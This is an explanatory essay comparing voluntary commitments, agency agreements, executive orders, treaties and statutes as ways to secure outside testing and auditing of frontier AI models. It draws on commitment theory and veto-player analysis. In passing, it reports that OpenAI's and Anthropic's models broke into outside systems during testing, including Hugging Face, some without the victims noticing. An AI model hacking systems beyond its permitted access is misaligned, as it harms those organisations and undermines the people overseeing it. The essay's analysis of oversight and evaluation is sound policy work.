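# Voluntary Commitments, Agency Agreements, Treaties and Statutes: Which Form of Outside Access to AI Systems Lasts

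## Outside access to AI systems and the legal forms it can take

Outside access is the ability of people who do not work for an AI developer to test its systems or inspect its safety records. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. Several US state laws set the threshold for frontier models at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. The company that trains such a model knows what data went into it, how it behaves with its safety filters off and how it performed on internal tests. Everyone else has to take the company's word for these things unless outsiders can check them.

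Since 2023 outsiders have done a fair amount of checking of AI systems, under arrangements that differ greatly in legal strength. Some rest on a company's promise, some on an agreement with a government agency, and others on law. These arrangements can look much alike while everyone is willing to cooperate. The differences show when a government changes, a company no longer wants to cooperate, or nobody enforces what the parties agreed.

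### Who asks for access, and what they get

Government institutes are the best-known outside testers. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) wrote that the institute was not a regulator and that its research would depend on access to company models. Leading companies had already pledged such access to the institute's predecessor, a government taskforce. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and changed its name again in 2026. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons, which testers may need to judge whether a model would help someone build one and which other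 testers mostly lack.

Auditors look at the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. This access includes staff interviews, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. They sort audits into four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

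Companies sometimes invite independent specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research to test a model before release. Academics mostly work with whatever the public can use.

The public interface is the most limited form of access. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a tester using this interface cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safety training blocked the answer. A developer can resolve this by supplying a version without the refusals. According to CAISI, developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it announced its newest agreements.

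*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into grades. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the answers, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and lets testers retrain the model on their own data to see what it can do. With white-box access, they can see and change the model's internal workings. Developers can allow this without handing over the weights, the numbers produced by training that would let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Testers can work through a connection to the developer's servers or on its premises.

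Access to internal documents also varies widely. A developer might share full reports of its own tests, or only an assurance about them. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was better than nothing but gave METR little to examine.

The timing of access matters as much as its depth. Anybody can test a model after release, but by then it can already do harm. Testing before release is usually rushed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to build new ones or repeat those that failed. Long windows also have a drawback, because the developer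 may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

### Four legal forms

A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise that no law requires it to make. For example, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. One provision, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, has each company partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is debatable whether the companies made a firm promise. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, objected in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories merely "believe"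 each company "should" adopt the controls, and that the word "will" appears only where they agree to meet regularly. The closing lines are somewhat firmer, as the companies call themselves "committed to doing this". On either reading, the accord has no legal force, though its text leaves room for a later law.

An executive-branch arrangement rests on powers that officials already hold, so no legislature votes on it. One form is the agency testing agreement, which provides for model testing and which no statute requires the developer or the government body to sign. CAISI has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated its older ones to fit the current administration's priorities. Another form is the memorandum of understanding, which Britain uses. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* provides for priority technical access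 to the company's frontier models and runs for 36 months. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the two sides expect to exchange more technical information. Both memoranda state that they are voluntary and not legally binding.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to officials. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told several departments to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Some people in the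 negotiations had wanted compulsory testing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary framework.

The loosest form of access is an administrative privilege, which officials grant under existing powers and can withdraw without passing a law. A journalist's pass to a government building is a common example.

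A treaty right is access that one state owes another state, or an international body, under a binding agreement. Arms inspectors work under such rights. Cooperation between states on AI testing has tended to rely on looser agreements. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), for instance, describes a framework for the Australian and British institutes to share information and good testing practice. Governments generally choose a memorandum over a treaty when they do not want to be legally bound.

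A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only a later law or a court can remove it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which overlap with outside access but are not the same thing. The American AI Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, goes further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill was introduced on 10 November 2026 and would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) their covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by 30 more.

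The table shows how each arrangement usually ends in the United States and Britain, though the wording of a particular document can change this.

| Form | Who grants access | Who can end it | By what step | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer | The developer | A revised policy, or simply stopping | Usually nobody, unless a contract or another law catches the promise |
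| Agency testing agreement | The developer, by agreement with the agency | Either side | Notice, expiry or refusal to renew | Nobody, where the text disclaims legal force |
| Executive order | Officials on the president's instruction, and developers who choose to take part | The president or a successor | A new order | Nobody under the order itself, where it disclaims enforceable rights |
| Administrative privilege | An official | That official or a successor | A decision, often just a letter | The person who lost the access, mostly over unfair procedure |
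| Treaty right | A state | Any state that is a party, for itself | Formal notice, usually followed by a waiting period | Another state party, if both have accepted a court or tribunal |
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature or a court; for US state laws, Congress as well | Repeal, a ruling that the law is invalid, or preemption (federal law displacing state law) | The enforcer that the law names, others if the law lets them sue, and developers who challenge it |

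### Three threats, and two meanings of survival

A new government is the most visible threat to these arrangements. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). An arrangement that depends on one office-holder can also fail without an election. According to Lawfare, Trump called off the first planned signing of his own order on frontier models about three hours before the ceremony.

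A change in the developer's interests is harder to notice. Testing takes staff time, carries some risk of leaks and can delay a release, so a company that accepted this in a calm year may not do so when a competitor is about to launch. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires, and suggest that the benefits of wider access might therefore outweigh the drawbacks. But this observation suggests only that the access companies chose to give was worthwhile to them at the time. It doesn't show whether deeper access, or the same access under more pressure, would also be worthwhile.

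A rule can go unenforced without anyone deciding that it should, because the body responsible for it loses its staff, budget or interest. In late 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Secrecy can have much the same effect, because outsiders cannot easily hold a company to terms they have not seen. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework under the June order in early August 2026 but declined to publish it.

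An access arrangement can last in two senses. Formal survival means that it is still on the books, and working access means that outsiders actually get the access it describes. A statute can stay on the books for decades while nobody tests anything under it, and a company can keep admitting testers for years without any legal document. Working access is much harder to observe, because that requires knowing which evaluator had which model, for how many days, at what depth, and whether this was before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A missing test report may therefore mean that no test took place, or only that nobody published it.

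### One clause in four forms

Suppose a rule gives an evaluator 14 days with each model before release. That is longer than Apollo Research and the British institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much shorter than the 90 days that a draft of Trump's order would have given the government, according to an Axios report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, half of what the EU code treats as appropriate.

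As a voluntary commitment, the clause might read: "We will give an independent evaluator at least 14 days with each new frontier model before we release it." A hostile new government would have no law to repeal. If the evaluator is a private group, the government would have to pressure the company itself, which it has the means to do. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's model lines out of public access. If the evaluator is a government institute, the government could end the access by closing the institute. A reluctant developer could avoid the commitment more easily, either by editing the policy or by leaving it unchanged and describing its next model as an update to the last one.

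An agency testing agreement would read, "The developer will give the institute at least 14 days with each frontier model before public release. Either side may end this agreement on 30 days' notice." A hostile government can end this access by sending the notice, letting the term run out, or telling the institute to stop asking for models. The developer can also send notice. If the agreement is not legally binding, the developer can instead fail to deliver the next model, though this would annoy a government that may be a large customer.

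An executive order can say that the commerce secretary "shall obtain" 14 days with each model, but it binds only the secretary unless Congress has given the secretary power to compel companies. Without that power, the result is something like the June order, a framework through which developers may offer access. Its "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days complies. The period runs to the day trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public release. A new president can end such an order with one signature, and a developer that doesn't want to give access can decline while the order is in force. If the institute let a private evaluator join its tests, that access would be an administrative privilege, which an official could end by email.

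A treaty puts the duty on states: "Each party shall ensure that evaluators named by the other party have at least 14 days with each frontier model developed in its territory before release." A government that opposed the arrangement would have to give notice of withdrawal and wait out the notice period, though American presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress. Any law its legislature had passed to carry out the treaty would stay in force until repealed. The government entitled to send evaluators could end the arrangement more easily, by sending none. The developer is not a party and cannot withdraw, so to avoid the evaluations it would have to persuade its own government to leave or develop its models in a country outside the treaty.

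A statute might provide: "No developer shall release a frontier model until the institute has had access to it for at least 14 days. The attorney general may seek a penalty for each violation." A hostile government would need a legislative majority to repeal this, and in the US Senate usually 60 of 100 votes to end debate. It could instead leave the law in place and tell the attorney general not to bring cases. Closing the institute would make less sense, because on a literal reading no company could then release a frontier model. Drafters guard against that kind of stalling with a default, as in the American AI Security Act, which would permit release if the government failed to finish its review in time. The default protects developers from a slow or obstructive agency, but it would also let a government that disliked the law end the reviews by doing nothing, without repealing the law.

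A reluctant developer facing the same statute could lobby for repeal, ask a court to strike the law down or, if a US state had passed it, press Congress to preempt it. All of these are slow and public. It would be easier to comply minimally, with 14 days of black-box access and a low cap on the number of questions, since the clause specifies how long access must last but not how deep it must be. The developer could also release early and pay the penalty, if that was less than the value of a two-week lead.

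## The case for promises and agreements without new law

Most people who want no new AI law accept that outsiders should check AI systems. They disagree with supporters of statutes about who should set the terms, and they expect developers to offer useful access sooner than a legislature could compel it. The Trump administration and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, take this view. Johnson called for voluntary commitments while other members introduced bills for mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). David Sacks, the Trump adviser behind the voluntary framework in the June order, defends the approach bluntly. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said safety was up to the developers and said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic."

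Some of the companies hold a milder version of this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a voluntary accord with Trump, but they seem to regard such promises as a stopgap until a law passes. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that the most effective approach was to regulate every American frontier developer and require third-party audits, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

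### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the one-page document that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It calls for four layers of controls and audits:

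1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
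4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They said that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed to taking them whether or not anyone requires them to. When journalists asked whether the accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." He also compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

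The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker commitment on board committees, which they "will aim to" have meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

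### Speed and revision

Companies can make promises quickly. In May 2023 President Biden called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He had a first set of voluntary commitments in July and a second in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The 2026 accord took about as long. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during internal testing. By late September six companies had signed the accord, which includes a clause on models that hack.

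A federal statute takes much longer. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, but overriding a Trump veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard. This is a real obstacle, but the administration can hardly use it to argue for promises, since Trump would be the one vetoing the bill. At the state level, California's legislature passed a law on audit standards in the same month as the accord.

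Promises are also easy to change, since a company can rewrite its policy in an afternoon. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". A rule that names particular tests could be out of date before an agency finished writing it. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* makes the same point about any framework that tries to prescribe every technical safeguard.

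It can weaken the policy just as quickly, and Robinson drew the opposite conclusion from the pace of releases, calling self-policing "no substitute for hard law". The need for flexibility is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but a statute could require effective controls and independent testing in general terms and leave the methods to auditors. The National Law Review suggests that a duty of this kind may age considerably better than technical specifications.

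### Promises under a new government

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on the first day of his second term, and his administration has since cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that he brought back pre-release review as a voluntary framework in June 2026, 17 months after abolishing the earlier version.

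The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House under Biden needed no renewal after he left office. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, listed them among the existing building blocks of an American safety framework, alongside developers' work with CAISI. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that promises last, but it mainly shows that they survive formally. A company can cite an old pledge in a policy paper to help its case without giving outsiders access to its systems.

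The accord may also depend on the present government more than its wording suggests. The companies wrote that they would act whether or not they were required to, but they set dates only two months later, at a meeting with the administration's task force. If a later president dissolved the task force, the promises would stand, but there might be nobody in government to ask about them.

### Why a company might keep its word

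Sacks made the argument from self-interest most fully in a post on 13 September 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. Amodei had called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead without waiting for Washington. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punished models that behaved unpredictably. After Hugging Face, he thought, giving up some power for reliability was good business.

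Others make similar points more mildly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the accord's audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could also pursue a company that breaks a public promise. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the most developed defence of the accord, relies on the FTC for enforcement.

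Companies have done things that no federal law required. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both offered before the accord to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access." On paper, that is deeper access than anything in the accord. In the week of the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns. CAISI had completed its more than 40 evaluations without any power to demand a model.

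These incentives affect only conduct that people find out about. Basu reports that on the day of the signing the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some of the organisations whose systems OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Liability also comes after the damage, as safety advocates replied when Sacks cited existing law (The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Sacks himself describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly at the frontier, and unhappy customers of a duopoly have few alternatives.

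The threat of regulation may matter more than customers do. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A company that expects a law may well prefer to show that it doesn't need one, but only while a law remains a real possibility. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI rules. If he succeeded and no federal law replaced them, companies would face less of the pressure that makes their promises credible.

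### The trouble with early statutes

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues against leaving AI regulation to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. When Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2026, CCIA asked the governor to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. A developer with one model for the whole country could face different definitions, deadlines and reporting requirements in each state, and a small company would have fewer lawyers to deal with them.

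CCIA also estimates that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if federal law displaced the states' AI rules. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is better read as a statement of how much the group thinks is at stake than as a measurement. The 131 laws are also a poor guide to the burden of outside access, because they cover AI in general.

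The worry that laws will lock in bad rules is harder to dismiss. Several state laws cover only models built with more than a set amount of computing power. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less, those models would fall outside the laws until each legislature acted. Cato raises a similar worry about auditors. A government licensing scheme can become slow or restrictive, whereas the accord lets each company hire any qualified firm it likes.

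But CCIA is arguing for one national rulebook, which would itself be a law, so its complaint about the patchwork supports a federal statute at least as well as it supports voluntary promises. The accord could also produce a patchwork, since the six companies may each hire a different auditor with a different method.

### What the accord leaves open

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The National Law Review notes that the text sets no qualifications, standards of independence or testing methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the audits but wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. In his September post, Sacks accused the industry of pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and he has dismissed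 outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If he is right about METR, auditors chosen by the companies seem unlikely to reassure him.

The text also doesn't specify what the auditor may see. The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which could perhaps be done from records and interviews without testing a model, let alone one with its safeguards removed. The text also sets no date by which the work must end, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met the deadline even if the auditor doesn't report for two years.

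The accord states no penalty for a breach. Cato likes the accord but worries that its vagueness gives officials wide latitude. It asks who would judge whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, and whether the government might punish a company through export controls instead of the courts. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and a new laboratory could ignore the document.

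A defender can reply that nobody should expect a 308-word text to settle these things, and that the companies can settle them at their regular meetings. The Center for AI Safety thinks the meetings could be the most important part. The meetings carry a legal risk, because competitors who agree to slow down or limit their products may breach antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google on that theory. Amodei had said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. It is unclear whether the accord works as one.

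### The facts this case depends on

The case depends most on whether developers give outsiders the promised access even when doing so disrupts their own plans. Hiring an auditor in December is weak evidence of this because it disrupts little. Stronger evidence would be a company letting an evaluator test a model before a launch it was in a hurry to make, then delaying the launch when the evaluator found a problem.

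The argument from flexibility holds only if companies have used their freedom to update their promises as their models changed. If they have mostly loosened their policies when a rival got ahead, flexibility counts against promises. Similarly, the argument about changes of government holds only if outsiders kept getting access after January 2025. The 2023 commitments are still on a website, but that doesn't establish that access continued.

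Reputation and liability can hold companies to their promises only if outsiders learn of broken ones soon enough to matter and some customer, court or official then acts. The threat of regulation must also remain credible, which depends more on Congress and the states than on the companies.

The objection to early statutes holds only if legislatures fix bad laws more slowly than companies fix bad promises, and if the state laws conflict in ways that a developer can't resolve by following the strictest one. With only three states' frontier AI statutes to compare, anyone can check for conflicts by reading them side by side.

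## The case for statutes and treaties

Supporters of binding law can accept that companies make promises quickly and often mean them. They worry that companies may break those promises when keeping them goes against their interests. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. If a party stays free to change its mind, others cannot safely plan around its promise, even if the promise was sincere when it was made.

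### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

The standard account comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which is about economic policy. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will build no dams to protect them. Once people have built houses there, its best choice is to build the dams anyway. People foresee this, so they build the houses. Patents pose a similar problem. After someone has invented a product, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

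Shortsightedness is not the cause. A government can weigh the whole future correctly every time it decides, and still do worse than one that had tied its hands. In the two-period version of the model, S is society's welfare, x₁ and x₂ are people's choices in each period, π₂ is the government's policy in the second period, and the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives will satisfy

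(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan fixed in advance has one more term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is how the policy people expect later affects what they do earlier. By the second period they have already acted, so a government that decides afresh leaves this term out. The two policies are the same only if expectations don't affect earlier choices, or if those choices don't affect welfare.

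A law that requires outside access to AI systems can benefit the developers it binds. Suppose a developer promises in January to give an evaluator 14 days with the model it will release in September. The promise immediately earns it goodwill worth $50 million, because a large customer signs a contract and Congress shelves a bill. Giving the access will cost $30 million in September, so the developer gains $20 million over the year if it keeps its promise. But by September it already has the goodwill, so it would do better to skip the test. If the customer and Congress expect this, they give it nothing in January, and the developer loses the $20 million gain. A law requiring it to give the access would make the promise credible and leave the developer $20 million better off.

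These invented figures leave out reputation. A developer that breaks its word in September may get no goodwill the following January, and the case for voluntary promises relies heavily on this. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) explain that a ruler can win lenders' trust through a record of good behaviour or by accepting rules that he cannot escape. They argue that relying on a good record has very seldom worked, because financial strain eventually drove rulers to break their agreements. A king whose survival depends on winning a war cares little about the loans he may want in ten years. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. He paid the interest that year but refused to repay the loan, and made the lenders renew it year after year. They did not get their money back until 1628.

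After the Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Over the 1690s, the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% to between 6% and 8%. War with France explains why the government wanted to borrow more, but the falling rate suggests that lenders thought their money was safer.

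A developer in a close race is rather like a king at war. If it believes that coming second would finish it, then in the week before a launch it will care little about its reputation in three years' time. The comparison between lenders and evaluators is weaker. Parliament represented the wealth holders, so the lenders more or less held a veto over changes to their own loans, whereas evaluators have no such power over Congress. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that requiring more bodies to agree can make a government's promises more credible, but that this depends on the partisan interests in the society. An AI testing law would therefore need some body with a veto whose members want the testing to continue.

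### Hurdles to repeal

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each body agree more closely with each other.

A president can revoke an executive order alone, so opponents of a testing programme that rests on one need to win the presidency only once to end it. To repeal a federal statute, they usually need a House majority, 60 Senate votes and the president's signature together, so supporters can protect it by denying them any one of these. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes the political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who concluded that the survival of anything enacted under such a system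 is "virtually guaranteed". That is probably too strong even for formal survival, and a law that survives may still not be enforced.

To become law in 2027, an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and would probably face a Trump veto. Once it passed, the same 60-vote threshold and veto power would help protect it from repeal by a hostile majority. That protection is a reason to accept a long wait for a statute, though it doesn't help with models released in the meantime.

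The argument is much weaker in Britain. Tsebelis counts only one veto player in a Westminster system, where a single party normally controls both the government and the legislature. Moe and Caldwell likewise thought that politicians in parliamentary systems could not use legislation to make policies last. A British testing law would still be harder to end than the memoranda with Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because ministers would have to introduce a repeal bill and defend it in public. But a new government with a solid majority could repeal the law fairly quickly.

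The same protection makes a statute harder to adapt. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. A statute that set only general duties would leave more room to adapt. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court*, suggests that Congress leave the testing methods to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. But that would give discretion back to the officials the law was supposed to bind.

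### Why politicians write detailed rules

In Moe's work on political uncertainty, a group that wins a fight over a new agency knows that its opponents may control the agency after the next election, with every legal right to undermine it. So the group uses its power while it has it to protect the agency from politicians, even those it might later want to influence the agency. De Figueiredo's list of the methods Moe described includes rigid mandates and procedures, professional staff who will defend their independence, a place in a friendly part of the government, limits on political oversight and a larger role for the courts. The result is often clumsy, and Moe thought the winners would never choose it "on technical grounds alone".

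Drafters who trusted the government's testing institute might write a law under which it "shall evaluate frontier models as appropriate". If they expected hostile officials to take over later, they would specify which models to test, for how many days, with what depth of access, and who may sue if the tests don't happen. The detailed law will become outdated sooner, but later officials would find it much harder to neglect quietly.

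Detailed rules do not always protect an agency, because the losing side also helps write the law. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on Moe's 1989 essay, uses the US workplace safety agency as an example. Labour unions burdened it with devices meant to force it to act, while business groups used the compromise to split up its structure. De Figueiredo adds that rival groups sometimes leave each other's programmes alone, and that uncertain elections make this easier. In his model, when elections are fairly predictable, only the group that seldom wins insulates its programmes. Supporters of AI testing therefore have most reason to want detailed rules if they think their influence is temporary.

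### What a statute adds in practice

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, makes the most developed current case for a federal statute in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Bullock defends much of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would cover frontier developers whether or not they wanted to take part, and would let CAISI penalise a company that failed to hire an auditor or open its records in time. It would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

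Licensing is the part of the draft that matters most for the quality of access. Bullock expects that if developers pick and pay their own auditors, as they will under Illinois's law, auditors will compete to be the least demanding. Under the federal draft, CAISI would license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those who fell short. Bullock doubts that a state government could run such a system for technology companies based elsewhere. He also argues that the federal government should start building the necessary expertise before a crisis, because it can't do so in days or even months. His institute, LawAI, estimates that building that expertise will take years.

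A statute can also protect developers. When the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Bullock notes, it relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. A statute could set the grounds for such a decision in advance and let the company challenge it in court. But Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that a new framework would achieve nothing if the executive kept its unrestricted export-control power, because officials could bypass the framework.

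Developers have asked for compulsory testing. OpenAI's June blueprint, which Khan reproduces and annotates, says the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". It proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stronger regime, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, commenting on a White House order on AI, wrote that Congress "bears the ultimate responsibility for writing the rules", according to Pelican Institute's *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence*. Agreement that Congress should act therefore extends well beyond AI safety groups, though those who agree would want quite different laws.

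### The separate case for treaties

A country with no frontier developer can regulate AI products sold on its territory, and a large market can win substantial concessions from foreign companies this way. Such a country has much less power over a company's unreleased models, and none over the company's own government, which may forbid outside access. The June export order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, and its wording covered evaluators as well as customers.

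Looser arrangements do not give foreign testers a right to test American models. According to LawAI, Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, carrying out a commitment it made in the 2024 Seoul Statement of Intent to support such institutes and the networks between them. That commitment does not entitle German testers to access American models. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would direct American agencies to form "alliances or coalitions" with allies on research and technical standards, but it would not give those allies a right to test.

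The legal difference is clearest in a trade dispute between the United States and Nicaragua. A 1956 treaty guaranteed freedom of commerce between them, and either side could end it on a year's written notice. On 1 May 1985 the United States banned trade with Nicaragua and gave notice the same day. The International Court of Justice (ICJ 1986) held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it. Nicaragua's treaty rights continued through the notice year, so the court found that the embargo was a breach. The court considered economic aid more voluntary, and held that cutting it off would breach the treaty only in exceptional circumstances. Model access that a government allows as a courtesy looks much more like the aid than the trade.

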